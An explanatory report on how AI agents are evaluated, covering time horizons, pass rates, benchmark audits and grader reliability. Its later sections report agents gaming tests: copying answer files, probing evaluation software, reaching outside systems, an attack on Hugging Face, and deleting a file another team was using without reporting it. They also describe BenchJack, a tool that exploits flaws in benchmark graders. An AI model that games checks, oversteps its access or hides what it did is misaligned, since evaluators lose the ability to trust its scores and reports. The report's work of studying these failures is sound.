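METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were passing too many of its tasks to be measured well. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model reached the edge of the range, at roughly 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above that are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

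METR has since used other kinds of evidence as well. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The tasks included one that involved conceptual arguments and a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

METR has also used the speedrun to try out a measure in dollars instead of hours. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, an agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a human get the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget, and the human above it. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure counts partial progress and includes the cost of computing, which an ordinary time horizon ignores. But the results cover one task, and the estimated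 cost of human progress, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, is based on two interviews and a language model's guesses.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

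Longer tasks should help METR find where the strongest models begin to fail, but their human times are the hardest to establish, since few contractors will spend several weeks on a task to provide a single timing. For much longer tasks, the measure also becomes ambiguous. A person on a three-year project gets advice from colleagues and corrections from a manager, and METR says its tasks don't settle whether an agent with a three-year horizon should be able to work without that help.

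### From a trend to a threshold

METR's main defence of the time horizon is that it was never meant to give an exact figure for one model. The most important result was that horizons doubled every six to seven months over the long run. This trend is much more reliable than any single value because the horizons cover a large range.

GPT-2, released in early 2019, had a horizon of a second or so, and METR says it makes little difference whether the true value was half a second or three. Opus 4.5, released about 81 months later, had a horizon of 289 minutes. By a rough calculation, if GPT-2's horizon was half a second, the increase took about 15.1 doublings, or one every 5.4 months. If GPT-2's horizon was three seconds, the increase took 12.5 doublings, or one every 6.5 months. A sixfold error in GPT-2's value therefore changes the doubling time by about a month.

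Recent changes in the trend are less certain. When METR revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have guessed human times instead of measured ones, so a consistent error in the guesses could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may not extend to other work. Even people who know the trend well can misjudge how it will continue. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

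Suppose the software company decides that an agent may fix bugs overnight if its horizon is at least four hours. Opus 4.5 would qualify with 4 hours and 49 minutes. But the METR researcher who defends the trend also writes that he has no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The company would reject the agent at the first value and approve it at the second.

A reliable trend in time horizons doesn't show that any one model's horizon is accurate. If every task were really a third as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon would also be a third as long. The doubling time would stay the same, but Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 96 minutes, far below the company's threshold.

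The company could be more cautious and use the lower end of the interval. Opus 4.5 would then pass a threshold of one hour but not two. This is a reasonable way to account for METR's limited selection of tasks, but it doesn't account for the difference between those tasks and the company's bugs, and it leaves the success rate at 50%. If the company wanted 95% instead, the fitted curve would limit the agent to tasks of about two minutes. That figure isn't reliable either, and tasks that short would hardly justify installing the agent.

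Horizons are more useful for comparing agents than for judging one agent alone. METR measures every model against the same tasks and human times, so it considers comparisons somewhat less uncertain than individual horizons, though still too uncertain for a 10% difference to be meaningful. If one agent's horizon is five times another's, a company choosing between them has a good reason to try the agent with the longer horizon first.

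A low horizon can also justify rejecting an agent. Most of the differences between METR's tasks and real maintenance make the real work harder. If an agent usually fails ten-minute programming tasks with clear instructions, the company therefore has little reason to let it work unsupervised on ten-minute bugs that customers have described badly. For the same reason, an agent that passes the clearly specified tasks may still fail on the customers' bugs.

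## Counts of completed tasks

The software company could count how many bugs an agent fixes instead of timing tasks. This gives a pass rate, the share of attempts that a grader accepts, such as the refund agent's 90 out of 100. Time horizons are also calculated from passes and failures, so a mistake in deciding what passes affects both measures.

### How a pass rate is made

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 language models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Their procedure has the usual parts of such a test:

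1. Each task has a starting database, a customer's goal, a written policy and a set of tools.
2. Before each attempt, software restores the database, so nothing from an earlier attempt remains.
3. The agent talks to a language model that plays the customer and reveals some facts only if the agent asks.
4. The grader runs several checks on the final records, and for 30 of the tasks also on the agent's last reply. An attempt passes only if it passes every check, so a correct refund fails if the agent also altered another customer's order.
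5. The agent attempts each task 20 times, and the pass rate is the average over all attempts and tasks.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 66.5%.

Many smaller choices also affect the pass rate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch runs that set of 500 bug reports. Epoch uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so that the agent can't look up the human fix. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on how much text a model may process, and scores rose significantly. Two pass rates on the same benchmark may therefore reflect different tasks and conditions.

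### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a pass. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. A test of refund policy lacks this if an agent can pass by approving every request. Outcome validity means the grader accepts an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. The refund test lacks this if the grader accepts "I have issued your refund" when no money has moved. The conditions also rule out impossible tasks and graders that reject correct work.

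Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten prominent open-source benchmarks for agents. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The ten weren't a random sample, so the audit doesn't establish how common such flaws are in other benchmarks. Some flaws changed scores by only a few percentage points, but on one benchmark an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests, without solving any tasks.

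The audit also found that an agent can pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing, a result Caban cites. In 19 of the 50 tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rule and refuse. The grader mainly compares the final database with the correct one, which after a proper refusal is the original database. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. An agent built on GPT-4o, which could look up tickets and change bookings, scored only 35%. Scores on these tasks should therefore be compared with a baseline of 38% rather than zero.

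Outcome validity can fail in equally simple ways. *WebArena*, a test of agents that use websites, has a task whose correct answer is 63 minutes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a short account of the same audit, reports that an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and the language model used as the grader accepted it.

Graders also reject correct work. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks broke because the websites changed after the benchmark's release. The grader looked for parts of the page that no longer existed, so an agent could complete a task correctly and still fail. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

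Benchmark builders can repair such faults once they find them. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, one check looked for a "SLEEP" command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without the database running it. This mistake inflated scores by 32.5 points, and Zhu and colleagues corrected it while the benchmark was in development.

### OpenAI's two audits

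OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix the faults of an older benchmark. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500, the ones its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

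In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. In one case, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report doesn't mention. An engineer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three. Models often fixed the reported fault but failed the tests for the other two.

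The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no agent could pass them legitimately, a perfect agent would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, so faulty problems may have caused most of the top agents' apparent failures. A company that took a score of 80.9% to mean that the agent fails to fix one bug in five could have seriously underestimated it.

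The share of faulty problems among the other 362 could be quite different, because OpenAI chose to audit problems its model found hard. For problems that agents usually pass, tests that accept incorrect fixes are a bigger worry. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used results from stronger tests for the 30 highest-scoring agents. These tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes, which would lower a 78% pass rate by about 14 percentage points. SWE-bench Verified therefore fails some correct fixes and passes some incorrect ones, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

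Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark's problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original human fix or specific wording from the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a problem's identification code. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this exposure adds, but it makes narrow tests much more misleading, because a competent agent can fail them while a weaker one that has seen the answers passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled when the project had introduced that setting.

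OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined the flagged tasks in depth, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The unflagged tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so more of the 731 may be broken.

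The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and a model could pass others by guessing or remembering a hidden requirement. Because models can pass broken tasks, it would be wrong to adjust the score by adding or subtracting 30 points.

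OpenAI had built one of the two benchmarks it audited and recommended the other. Its findings are more credible because they embarrassed the company. Still, a developer whose scores have stopped rising also benefits from finding fault with the test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, and to add a second score wherever part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest.

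### Errors in recording results

A benchmark's published scores can be wrong even when its tasks and grading rule are sound. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two public leaderboards using only their released files. One of them, HAL, ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing records, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily conclude from this gap that a general-purpose agent is worse at airline work.

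The real cause was how the conversations ended. The grader ran only after a formal ending, such as a transfer to a human or a closing signal from the simulated customer. The general agent often sent a last message and stopped, so the grader ran on 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the other scaffold. HAL's software stored the ungraded conversations as failures. When Liu graded them from the saved records, the general agent's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the two scaffolds tied.

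Most of that gain came from tasks where the database should stay as it was. An agent may pass these tasks by doing very little, so the correction makes the comparison between scaffolds fair but doesn't prove that either is good at the work. But on tasks that required a change to the database, the general agent's pass rate rose from 28% to 33%, and it had made the required change itself in all 23 newly passed conversations.

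Liu found further errors when regrading old results from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with newer software. A documented correction to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the telecoms tasks, the software misread the type of four saved files and rebuilt their test environments without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed an ordinary-looking result. Liu examined only two leaderboards, so it is unknown how often such errors occur elsewhere.

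HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but did not change the archived scores. One of Liu's remedies is to publish the share of attempts that the grader examined, which takes almost no effort. Few readers would have drawn conclusions from a 30% pass rate if the leaderboard had also shown that 51% of attempts were graded.

### When graders disagree

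Benchmarks can compare an agent's work with an answer key, but a shop has no answer key for real customers. Companies therefore often have a language model read the conversation and decide whether the agent did well. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether this gives the same results. Im ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and graded each one in four ways:

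- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key
- a language model that read the conversation
- the same model with the company's policy added
- a simple rule that checked only whether the agent changed the database when it should have, and left it alone when it shouldn't

When the language model graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, because it passed 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark had failed. The pass rate for the same agents' work was about 53% under the benchmark's scoring and 96% under the language model's.

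To find out which was closer to the truth, two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and then settled their disagreements. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly (task), kept to the policy (policy), and changed the database only when it should have (commitment). The table gives each grader's agreement with their labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

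| Grader | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Language model | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Language model with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Passing everything | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The language model did little better on task and commitment than a grader that passes everything, and no grader beat that baseline on policy. The two human annotators also found policy difficult, giving the same answer on only 74% of conversations even after they had agreed on a clearer criterion.

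In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking it should have refused to cancel. The language model passed all 11, while the benchmark's scoring and the simple rule both flagged all of them. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six. With the policy added, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered entirely correct.

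The benchmark's scoring was also imperfect. By the weighted estimates, it failed the agent in 11.2% of all conversations when the annotators thought the agent had handled the task correctly, and passed it in 7.0% when they thought it hadn't. On balance, the benchmark's count slightly understated the agents' competence. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because eleven forbidden changes are a small sample and the annotators were Im and a colleague from the same organisation. The difference between 53% and 96% doesn't depend on the human labels.

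### How many tasks, and how many tries?

Even with a perfect grader, an agent that isn't good enough can pass by chance. Suppose the company will accept any agent that passes at least 80% of its test, and a developer offers one whose true reliability is 70%. If its attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *x* passes in 20 tasks is C(20, *x*) × 0.7^*x* × 0.3^(20−*x*), where C(20, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* tasks it passes. Adding this up for 16 to 20 passes gives the agent about a 24% chance of being accepted.

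The developer can raise those odds without improving the agent. If the agent takes the test five times, with 20 new tasks each time, and the developer reports only the best result, the chance of at least one score of 16 or more is 1 − (1 − 0.2375)^5, or about 74%.

| What the developer must report | Chance for an agent with 70% reliability |
|---|---|
| At least 16 of 20, one try | 24% |
| At least 16 of 20, best of five tries | 74% |
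| At least 80 of 100, one try | 2% |
| At least 80 of 100, best of five tries | 8% |

If the developer had to combine the results of all five tries at the 20 tasks, the agent would need 80 passes out of 100, and its chance of getting them would be about 2%. The same attempts can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on whether the company sees all of them.

Good agents can also fail small tests. An agent with a true reliability of 85% would score below 16 out of 20 about 17% of the time, and below 80 out of 100 about 7% of the time.

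Repeating a test on the same tasks usually changes the score less than these figures suggest, because many results stay the same from one attempt to the next, as METR found with GPT-5. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two settings, ten times each on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of an agent's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at the setting meant to make a model's output the same every time. A developer that reports a gain of two or three points from one run may therefore not have improved its agent.

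Leaderboards often rank agents on smaller differences than this. Dong and colleagues compared the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that all scored between 76% and 80%, with no significant difference between any pair. The largest gap between adjacent agents in the ranking was 1.4 points, while the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. The ranking therefore gives the software company little reason to choose the first agent over the tenth.

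### Successes in a row

An unattended agent has to succeed repeatedly. Suppose it has a 90% chance of fixing each bug, and an engineer checks its work only after every eight bugs. The chance that it fixes all eight is 0.9^8, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of fixing all eight, it would need a 98.7% chance of fixing each one.

This calculation is for eight different bugs chosen at random. The result can be quite different for eight attempts at the same bug. If an agent fixes 90% of bugs on every attempt and the other 10% on none, it has a 90% chance of fixing a randomly chosen bug in all eight attempts. Its average pass rate is the same as that of an agent with a 90% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt, but repeated attempts at the same bugs distinguish the two.

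Testers report two figures from repeated attempts. The first, written pass@*k*, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and the other, pass^*k*, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent passed a task *c* times in *m* attempts, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as follows and average over all tasks:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

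For example, suppose an agent passed a task in seven of ten attempts. Of the 120 possible sets of three attempts, 35 contain only passes and one contains only failures. The agent's pass^3 is therefore 35/120, or 29%, and its pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%.

The gap between pass rate and consistent success is large for the strongest models too. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, with a pass rate of 66.5%, succeeded on 47.5% of tasks in all 20 attempts. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have done so on about 0.03% of them. The model is therefore dependable on nearly half of the tasks and much less so on the rest. Kimi K3's pass rate was only nine points lower, at 57.4%, but it succeeded every time on just 17.6% of tasks. Someone who compared only the pass rates would miss most of the difference in consistency between the two models.

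Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.9% every time. Which figure matters depends on the use. The model might suit a programmer who can run it repeatedly and recognise a good answer, but it would be a poor fit for the refund desk, where the shop can issue each refund only once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that users lose trust when an agent approves a request once and denies it the next time.

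*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. The company could use such a list to decide which tasks to hand over, but it would need enough attempts at each task to justify the label "always". An agent that passes all 20 of 20 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 14% on that task.

### What equal counts can hide

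Suppose the shop tests two agents on 80 simple returns and 20 disputed ones, and both pass 90. The first passes all the simple returns and 10 of the disputed ones. The second passes 70 of the simple returns and all the disputed ones. If half of the shop's real requests are disputes, the first agent will handle 75% of requests correctly and the second about 94%. Their test scores were equal only because the tester chose four simple returns for every disputed one.

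An average can also hide a kind of work that an agent can't do at all. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, has three types of task, labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts. A company that sees only the average could assign such an agent work that the agent will almost certainly fail.

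Passing attempts can differ as much as failing ones. Dong and colleagues reran some programming tasks with three models that couldn't be distinguished by their pass rates. One task was to speed up code for a financial calculation, and every attempt by all three models passed. Claude Opus 5's code typically ran 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the other two models' code typically ran 1.3 times as fast. The test measured these speeds but recorded only whether they met a threshold.

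For the shop, the most important thing the count omits is the cost of each failure. If an agent fails 10 of 100 tasks, and each failure is a refusal of a valid refund that takes $5 of an employee's time to put right, the failures cost $50. If one of the ten is instead a $1,000 refund to a thief, they cost $1,045. To compare agents by cost, the shop would multiply the frequency of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results.

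Expensive failures are often too rare for a test to measure. If an agent makes no fraudulent payments in 100 test requests, its true rate could still be as high as 3% by the 3/*n* formula, which is 60 fraudulent payments a week at 2,000 requests a week.

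## How tests are gamed

All of these figures rest on the assumption that an agent passes a task by doing it. Suppose one of the agents the software company is testing finds the testers' file of correct fixes and copies them. It scores 100 out of 100. Adding tasks or checking each fix more strictly wouldn't lower the score, because the copied fixes are correct. This is gaming, which means raising a score in ways that don't reflect the construct. An agent can game a test while taking it, and its developer can do so beforehand through training or afterward by choosing which results to publish.

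### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people rely on them to control something. This is Goodhart's law, which people now usually shorten to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before anyone competes on the company's test, agents with higher scores may well be better at fixing bugs. Once a contract depends on the score, developers will look for ways to raise it, including some that don't improve the fixes.

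David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms behind the law, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the score. Suppose ten agents would each fix 80% of such bugs in the long run. On a test of 100 bugs, their scores will vary by luck, and the top score will average about 86%. A company that picks the top scorer will still get an agent that fixes 80% in the long run. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, since a tester who knows the size of the random errors can correct the top scores for them.

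In extremal Goodhart, a score is a good measure of the goal over its usual range but not at the extreme. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, once an agent has solved all but the faulty problems, writing better fixes no longer raises its score, and any further gains come from guessing or memorization.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a score and a goal rise together without one causing the other. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that long answers may tend to be better because they contain more information. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, agents that run many checks before submitting a fix may do well because they are careful, and rewarding the number of checks may produce agents that run more checks without being more careful.

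In adversarial Goodhart, the agent deliberately manipulates the measure, for example by copying the stored fixes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described its models as too weak to do this but suggested that later models might be able to.

How much harm this does depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a score *M* as the goal *G* plus an error *ξ*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the law has only a very weak effect. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores among the top scores go with lower values of the goal. This result doesn't apply exactly to pass rates, which can't exceed 100%, but a flaw in a test can create errors of this sort. If 98 honest agents score between 60 and 90, and two poor ones use the flaw to score 100, a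 company that picks the top scorer will get a poor agent.

### Gaming by developers

A developer can benefit from regressional Goodhart by submitting many versions of an agent and publishing only the best score. With ten versions that each average 80 on a test of 100 bugs, this adds about six points, much as reporting the best of five tries helped a weak agent to pass. The developer doesn't have to be dishonest, since it has good reason to test ten versions and sell the one that does best. But it shouldn't advertise that version with the score used to choose it. A tester can remove the gain by giving the chosen version a fresh test of 100 bugs, on which it will again average 80. The tester can also require developers to state how many versions they submitted.

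Training towards a test is harder to judge. An agent that has trained on the test's own tasks may remember the answers. One that has trained on thousands of similar bugs has probably become better at fixing them, so part of its gain in score is real. The company can check for the part that isn't by changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the programming project or the wording of the bug report, and seeing how far the score drops.

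Training can also unintentionally teach an agent to please the grader. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run because the agents had learned to address reviewers not mentioned in their instructions and to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

A developer may publish an inflated score without knowing how the agent got it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the original fixes in the projects' stored history. If those count as failures, the score falls to about 61%.

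### How far a score can rise without competence

Wang's team at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a program that attacked eight leading agent benchmarks instead of attempting their tasks. It solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

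The team then automated the search for flaws with BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to map how a benchmark works, look for known kinds of flaw, and build an exploit. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model during the test. Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine, including OSWorld. The 73% score on OSWorld a month earlier had therefore reflected the limits of the attack more than the strength of the test.

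BenchJack reported 219 benchmark flaws, which fall into eight classes. The agent may share a workspace with the grader, have access to the answers, or have permissions it doesn't need. The grader may run code that the agent supplied, rely on results that the agent could have altered, or follow instructions hidden in the agent's text. It may also accept loose matches, or check for something easier than the task. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can make the whole score meaningless.

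After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices that a patch can't undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

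The study shows what score an agent could get without competence, but not how agents got their published scores. An agent may have honestly fixed 80% of the bugs on a flawed benchmark, but someone who sees only the score can't distinguish it from an agent that exploited the flaw. The zeros for WebArena and OSWorld mean only that BenchJack found nothing more to exploit, and a stronger attacker might find something.

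### How often agents cheat

Agents also take shortcuts that nobody asked them to look for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five attempted to cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that models looked up answers online, probed the evaluation software and attacked systems unrelated to the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. In one test, which AISI's setup error had made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, during a cyber evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly focused on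 how the evaluation's scorer worked.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating raises scores by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and auditing all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful ones.

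Different definitions probably explain part of this gap. *Every Model Cheats* also counts failed attempts to cheat, as well as any web search that names the challenge, even if the model never downloads a solution. Some models may have searched for an answer, found nothing useful and then solved the task themselves. The 26.1% could therefore understate what the models can do on their own.

#### CheatBench

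CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, tests whether agents will cheat when they have the chance. Each task includes an expectation of honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and a definition of which act counts as cheating. In one task, the agent enters a tournament in which players use what they can see in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. An agent that notices the pointer is counted as cheating only if it tries to read the file.

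Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories of task and found overall cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. An agent's rate in one category poorly predicted its rate in another. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2% of board games. Rates also varied with the scaffold, and Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with its developer's scaffold and 96.6% with a general one.

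These percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary tests. Several tasks are impossible to pass honestly. In a jigsaw task, for example, the checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number, though the agent doesn't know this. CheatBench therefore measures what an agent does after honest work has repeatedly failed. The overall figure also averages different measures, including how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinions. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

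In a newer test, Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8% of scenarios and GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). CheatBench gave a similar figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75%.

#### Do stronger models cheat more?

AISI found that stronger models weren't more likely to cheat than weaker ones, and attributed differences in cheating to how developers had trained the models. The account that includes *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, cites contrary evidence. When researchers gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, the more capable models generally cheated more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the results mixed.

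CheatBench suggests one reason for the conflict, which is that finding a shortcut takes some skill, but training affects whether a model uses it. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and also acted on fewer of those they found. Claude Opus 5.5 is among the newest models and cheated least, while GPT-5 still cheated in 95% of the photograph tasks. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will be honest because it is weak or because it is strong.

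### What a gamed pass shows

A pass is evidence of competence only if competent agents are more likely to pass than incompetent ones. If a competent agent would pass a task 90% of the time and an incompetent one 30%, a pass triples the odds that the agent is competent. If both can game the test by finding and copying the stored answers, both pass every time, and a pass doesn't change the odds.

A pass gained by gaming a test can still be evidence of skill. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had obtained information about one task's hidden tests and, in another task, had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. An agent that can do this knows a lot about software, and in a test of hacking it might be showing the skill being tested. But the software company wants to know whether the agent can find and repair a fault in its invoices, and breaking into a grader is only loosely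 related to that. The company would have to work out what the pass shows from the record of the attempt.

Another objection is that the instructions may not have forbidden the shortcut. A user who asks for a proof may want the agent to look up a published one, whereas looking one up in a job interview would be cheating. Phan and colleagues rely on such common-sense expectations, and an agent could reasonably misread some of them. That affects whether the agent did anything wrong, but an agent that innocently copied an answer still hasn't shown that it could have produced one.

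The best objection to discounting passes that relied on shortcuts is that people use shortcuts at work. An engineer who finds a published fix for a bug will use it instead of inventing another, and her employer will approve. A shortcut should therefore count only if the agent could use it in the target domain and the company would want it to. Searching for existing fixes is part of maintaining public software, but fixes for private code aren't published, so a pass that relied on finding one doesn't show that the agent can maintain private code. A pass that relied on reading the grader's answer file shouldn't count in either domain, because real bugs don't come with one.

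Some shortcuts are also available in real work, where they cause harm. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A test that measured only the megabytes freed would have counted this as a success.

Passing a test by gaming it doesn't prove that an agent is incompetent either. The agent may have been able to fix the bug but found copying a fix easier. Still, the gaming is a reason not to leave the agent unsupervised, because nobody would be there to notice if it took another shortcut.

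#### Failure, success or no result?

Testers still have to decide how to score such attempts. Suppose the agent passes 60 of 100 bugs honestly, games 20 and fails 20.

| Treatment of the 20 gamed passes | Score | What it assumes about honest attempts at those bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60% | The agent would have failed them all |
| Count as successes | 80% | The agent would have passed them all |
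| Discard | 75% | The agent would have done as well as on the other 80 |

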